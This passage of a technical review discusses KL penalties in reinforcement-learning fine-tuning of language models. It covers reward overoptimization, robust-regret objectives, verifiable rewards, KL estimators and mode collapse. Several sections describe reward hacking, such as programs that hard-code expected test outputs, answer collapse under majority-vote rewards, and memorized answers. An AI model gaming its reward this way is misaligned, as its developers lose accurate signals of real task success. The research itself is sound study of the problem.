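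*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* includes two ensembles in its experiments. The policy was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The gold reward came from a separate reward model that agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward that each method reached, averaged over five seeds, and the proxy reward and KL divergence at that point. Rewards are gains over the starting model.

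| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Both ensembles peaked below plain PPO. So did BSPO, which penalizes unsupported tokens, although it beat PPO in Dai and colleagues' own experiments. These results cover one small policy and come from the developers of the method in the last row. The developers describe a grid search for their own method's settings, and a baseline can look weak if it is tuned less carefully.

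### Preparing for the worst reward

The last two rows of the table come from distributionally robust optimization, a technique from operations research that chooses the decision with the best worst case. Here an adversary may change the proxy scores for a prompt by a total of δ points, and the developer maximizes the reward under the worst such change. In the worst case, the adversary subtracts all δ points from the score of the policy's most likely response. The objective is then the average proxy reward minus δ times that response's probability, which pushes the policy to spread its probability over more responses, even ones that the proxy ranks low.

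The paper proposes minimizing the worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much less reward the policy gets than the best policy under the same altered scores. The adversary now does the most damage by adding points to a response that already scores well but has little probability, so the policy spreads probability mainly to responses that score close to the best. With three responses that score 2, 1 and 0 and a budget of δ = 4, maximizing worst-case reward gives each response a third of the probability, while minimizing worst-case regret gives them 58%, 33% and 8%. The paper proves that minimizing worst-case regret leads to at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case reward whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly.

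This hedge can fail badly when the proxy ranks the responses wrongly. With the four responses from the earlier example and a budget of 15 points, equal to the error, the worst-case regret policy gives the overrated response 93% of the time and has a gold reward of −4.5. The formula has no term for the reference model, so it treats a response that the reference writes once in 1,000 draws like any other. In training, the policy starts at the reference and moves gradually, which would help for a while.

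The paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a policy can pursue a wrong reward without correcting that reward. The same objection applies to a chi-squared limit, which also leaves the proxy's scores unchanged. The experiments don't test the objection directly, because none of the methods is PPO with a KL penalty.

Limiting the policy and correcting the reward are less distinct than this argument implies. Subtracting β·π/π_ref from each response's score is also a correction to the reward, and Huang and colleagues chose this term because it tracks how wrong the score could be. The worst-case regret method also uses drift, increasing the adversary's budget δ as the KL divergence from the initial model grows, on the grounds that the reward model's errors grow with it.

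All these corrections rely on indirect signs of error, such as rarity under the reference or disagreement between models. They can lower the score of a suspicious response, but they can't establish whether it is good. In the four-response example, under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the most common response to the overrated one 99.8% of the time, so a few human comparisons of the two would show that the proxy had the order wrong.

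## Is the penalty still needed when the reward is an automatic checker?

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is right, for example by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known answer or by running code against a test suite. Developers call a score from such a check a verifiable reward, and since 2025 they have used these rewards widely to train models that reason at length before answering. Many developers have also weakened or dropped the KL penalty.

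### What the offline argument predicts

The offline argument concerns errors on responses unlike the reward model's training data, but a checker that compares answers has no training data. It scores an answer the same way whether the reference gives it often or once in a billion draws. The average overestimate can't exceed √C times the root-mean-square error, so if the error is zero, the overestimate is zero, however large C is. If the penalty's only purpose were to guard against reward errors, developers could drop it without loss.

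Keeping the penalty would limit how often the model can answer correctly. Suppose a checker gives 1 point for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. By the formula for the optimal policy, the best penalized policy's odds of a correct response are e^(1/β) times the reference's. The table shows how often that policy solves a problem.

| Reference solves the problem | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
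| 10% of the time | 23% | 76% | 99.96% |
| 1% of the time | 2.7% | 22% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.3% | 2.7% | 96% |

A strong penalty keeps the policy from learning hard problems, while one of 0.1 or less hardly matters at the optimum. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so published values of β don't correspond exactly to these.)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the odds between correct responses don't change. As the penalty coefficient β shrinks, this policy approaches the reference model with its wrong responses removed. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, that limit has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the reference, or 6.9 nats when p is 0.1%. A perfect policy can therefore stay fairly close to the reference on problems the reference sometimes solves.

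### Which training recipes kept the penalty?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek kept the penalty but set its coefficient β to 0.001, so a drift of 10 nats reduced the reward by 0.01. It also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not limit the total drift.

Two open projects removed the penalty in March 2025. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared a KL term in the reward, a KL term in the training loss, and no KL term. The run without one had the highest average score on three benchmarks and produced the longest responses. They also say that KL terms slowed training, took extra computation and added a setting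 to tune. In a second comparison, an instruction-tuned Llama model also did better without a KL loss.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model, trained without the penalty, solved 48.1% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. DeepSeek's model built on the same base solved 47.0%. Open-Reasoner-Zero used a tenth as many training steps. The two recipes also differ in algorithm and data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

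*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the penalty for a different reason. It argues that a model learning to reason at length can end up far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. DAPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%, but its breakdown attributes the gain to five other changes and does not include removing the penalty.

DAPO's reason for dropping the penalty is strongest for problems that the starting model almost never solves. If the starting model succeeds once in a million attempts, the closest policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from it. At β = 0.1, the penalty on that policy is about 1.38, which exceeds its reward of 1. On easier problems, a policy can succeed without moving far from the starting model, although it may move far anyway.

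Other projects have differed on whether to keep the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in dropping it. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists REINFORCE++ and the method used to train Moonshot AI's Kimi models among those that kept one. In *OThink-MR1* (2025), which trained models to reason about images, performance first improved and then dropped as the weight on the penalty grew.

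In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1, and accuracy fell as β rose. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict the inputs and outputs of code did better without a penalty than at β = 0.1. These results agree with the offline argument's prediction, at least when each training batch comes from the current policy.

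### Rewards that are exact but wrong

A checker can apply its rule perfectly and still reward something the developer doesn't want. An answer checker accepts a lucky guess, and a test suite accepts a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. Hu and colleagues write that their simple rule leaves no room for reward hacking, but they had first removed multiple-choice and proof problems, which the rule could not judge reliably. For DAPO, a language model rewrote questions so that every answer was a whole number, because other formats are harder to parse.

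The checker accepts a lucky guess even if the reference model often makes the same guess, and no amount of extra data would change that, so these failures are not extrapolation error.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which the model trains without known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program counts the final answers exactly and rewards each solution that gives the most common one. In the experiments, accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply as the model converged on the same final answer to whole batches of unrelated problems.

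Training reinforces the most common answer in a group of solutions, whether or not it is right. Some of the network's weights affect that answer's probability on every problem, so it becomes slightly more common everywhere and is the most common answer in more groups. Once all the solutions in a group agree, they earn the same reward. GRPO updates the model only when rewards differ within a group, so training then stops.

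A KL penalty should resist this, but it adds up over tokens while the reward depends only on the final answer. Ye and colleagues therefore argue that changing the answer tokens and leaving the reasoning alone raises the reward with the smallest penalty. Suppose that the reference ends a typical solution with the answer 7 in 1% of cases. Always answering 7 adds 4.6 nats, which is a penalty of 0.023 points at their β of 0.005. Making each of 1,000 reasoning tokens 10% more likely adds 95 nats, a penalty of 0.48 points. Their lemma compares these penalties but doesn't show how training divides its changes between reasoning and answer, though their runs did collapse onto a single answer.

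Their remedy excludes the answer tokens from the update, so the model can increase its reward only by changing its reasoning. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one and had the model compare pairs of its solutions. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, close to the 43.9% from training with true answers. Ordinary majority voting reached 41.4% at its best checkpoint.

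With true answers, no single reply is right for every problem, so this collapse can't happen in the same form. But a model that sees the same problems repeatedly could memorize their answers with just as small a penalty. If the reference model gives a particular three-digit answer 0.1% of the time, the penalty for always giving it is 0.007 points at β = 0.001.

### Four ways to compute one penalty

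Much training code estimates the KL divergence from only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy happened to write. Let r be the reference's probability for such a token divided by the policy's. Shah and colleagues study two common estimates of the divergence,

K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.1, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. With the probabilities swapped, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less.

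The code can subtract either estimate from the reward, as early RLHF did, or add it to the training loss, as GRPO does. Changing the policy affects the average estimate by changing both the estimate for a given text and which texts the policy generates. A loss term captures only the first effect and a reward penalty only the second, so an estimate with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

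| Estimate and place | Average effect of the update | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Lowers the reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None, but adds noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Lowers the reverse KL, but also pushes the policy away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Lowers a forward KL at each token | Stable |

To see what goes wrong in the third row, suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the policy has lowered it to 0.001. In the rare cases where the policy writes the token, r is 990 and K3 is about 982. Subtracting K3 from the reward pushes the token's probability even lower, although the reference gives it a high probability. K1 would be −6.9, so subtracting it would reward the policy for writing the token.

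The two stable versions also perform differently. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. GRPO usually uses K3 in the loss, so some of the evidence against "the KL penalty" concerns a penalty with a different gradient. This difference can't explain all of that evidence, because accuracy also fell as β rose when Shah and colleagues used the correct version.

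The penalty did help in asynchronous training, where slightly outdated copies of the policy write the responses to keep the hardware from sitting idle. With long delays, training became unstable without a KL term, but either stable version of the penalty at β = 0.005 kept it steady. Because the reward was an exact check throughout, the penalty was compensating for stale samples, not reward errors.

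### Correct rewards, worse results on new problems

Overoptimization can also occur when the checker makes no mistakes. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with DAPO, rewarding correct final answers. The training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked and then fell. The same kind of check scored both sets of problems, so the model was learning habits that worked on its training problems but failed on new ones.

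Training was resumed from the best checkpoint, with that checkpoint as the reference and different penalty weights β. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, accuracy still declined, but later. At β = 1, accuracy did not collapse, but it stopped improving. With the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

Huang, Wu and colleagues blame the direction of the penalty. They argue that reverse KL only weakly penalizes a policy for abandoning good responses, so the policy can narrow to a few shortcuts. In their measurements, a larger β reduced the reverse KL much more than the forward KL, as this explanation predicts.

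Results from Shah and colleagues cast doubt on this explanation. The main ARMOR runs used the K3 estimate in the loss, and the average K3 update lowers a forward KL at each token. A second estimate, which Huang, Wu and colleagues describe as having unbiased gradients, gave the same pattern. The direction of the KL may therefore matter less than which texts it is measured on. Both estimates use only texts that the current policy writes, so once the policy no longer begins solutions in a certain way, the samples no longer include that kind of beginning.

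Their remedy fits this reading. They give each group of solutions one additional correct solution, written by the reference model. They also apply the update rule to a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger steps on tokens the reference favors. The added solutions alone stopped the collapse. The mixture alone raised the peak AIME 2024 score from 37% to over 40%, but the model still collapsed later. The table compares the full method with DAPO, each at its best checkpoint.

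| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 37.1% | 15.2% | 69.4% |
| | ARMOR | 43.0% | 18.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 37.0% | 28.1% | 71.7% |
| | ARMOR | 48.1% | 34.5% | 80.4% |

The checkpoints were chosen by their AIME 2024 scores, so the other two columns are the fairer test. With another base algorithm, the gains on the 7-billion-parameter model were smaller, and its scores on general science and knowledge questions fell by 1 to 2 points. ARMOR still keeps the policy near a reference, but does so using examples of the reference's correct work.

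### Does the penalty preserve variety?

Published claims about whether the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy narrows to a few kinds of response, seem to conflict. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty rules out collapse if the reference model gives every response some probability, because the optimal policy then does too. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward always creates pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

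Both claims are consistent with the formula for the optimum. If one response scores 0.5 points less than another, its relative odds fall by a factor of 148 at β = 0.1 and by a factor of about 10^217 at β = 0.001. The probability is never exactly zero, so the proof holds, but at β = 0.001 the response would never appear in practice.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues make a related point in a 2026 conference paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference's probabilities. On this account, the traditional explanation that reverse KL narrows a policy and forward KL broadens it matters less. Suppose two correct solutions earn the same reward, but the reference writes one of them a thousand times as often. The best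 penalized policy keeps that ratio at every β, so a narrow reference leads to a narrow policy even if training finds the exact optimum.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reverse KL divergence between the policy and a target distribution defined by the reward, not to the penalty to the reference model. That divergence is zero only when the policy matches the target. Minimizing it can favor a narrow policy when the network can't represent the target or training stops early, as is usual in practice. To counter this, the paper adds a term to GRPO that matches the policy's probabilities within each group of samples to a distribution based on their rewards.

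DAPO preserves variety by loosening the limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one round of updates. The usual clipping rule caps the increase at 20%, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to nearly 1. Raising the cap to 28% kept responses more varied and added 2 points on AIME 2024. So developers who drop the penalty sometimes replace some of its effects with other controls.

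### Readable reasoning and earlier skills

A checker that scores only the final answer does not reward readable reasoning. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep text coherent in 2019, when their labelers judged only style, and the term could be just as important for this with a checker. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek corrected this in the full R1 model by first fine-tuning on written examples and adding a reward for keeping to one language. R1-Zero had a KL penalty, but at β = 0.001 a drift of 100 nats reduced the reward by only 0.1 points, so we can infer little from its poor readability about what a stronger penalty would do.

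The evidence on whether models keep earlier skills gives less reason to keep the penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0 and found that the two usually made a similar trade-off between gains on a new task and losses on old ones, with exceptions for the Llama models and one instruction-following task. Hu and colleagues' unpenalized 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.3% for its base model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it rose from 55.1% to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning with a checker apparently does little damage to broad knowledge even without a penalty, though these tests don't cover conversation or writing style.

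### Does this say anything about learned reward models?

Training with checkers has succeeded without the penalty, as the offline argument implies it should. This doesn't confirm the argument, because the result is equally consistent with the view that the penalty only sets where training stops. Gao and colleagues also found no benefit from the penalty with learned reward models, where the argument implies it should help.

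Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained against learned reward models with a single update per batch, and their unpenalized runs did worse than penalized ones even when each was stopped at its best point. Hu and colleagues also made only one policy update per batch, so PPO's clipping had no effect, yet their unpenalized run did best with a checker as the reward. This difference fits the offline argument, although the two studies also differ in models, tasks and measures of quality.

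DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last stage of R1's training. Those rewards can be wrong about unfamiliar responses, however accurate the checker is on mathematics. The reasoning recipes therefore don't justify dropping the penalty in all reinforcement learning.

Researchers could run a controlled test on mathematics problems with known answers. They would train a reward model on pairs of the reference model's solutions, labeled by an automatic checker. They would then train policies against the checker and against the reward model, each with several values of β including zero, and compare the policies' true accuracy on new problems at each run's best checkpoint. According to the offline argument, the penalty should help only with the reward model. If it helped equally with both, its benefit would have to come from something other than protection against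 reward errors, such as steadier training.
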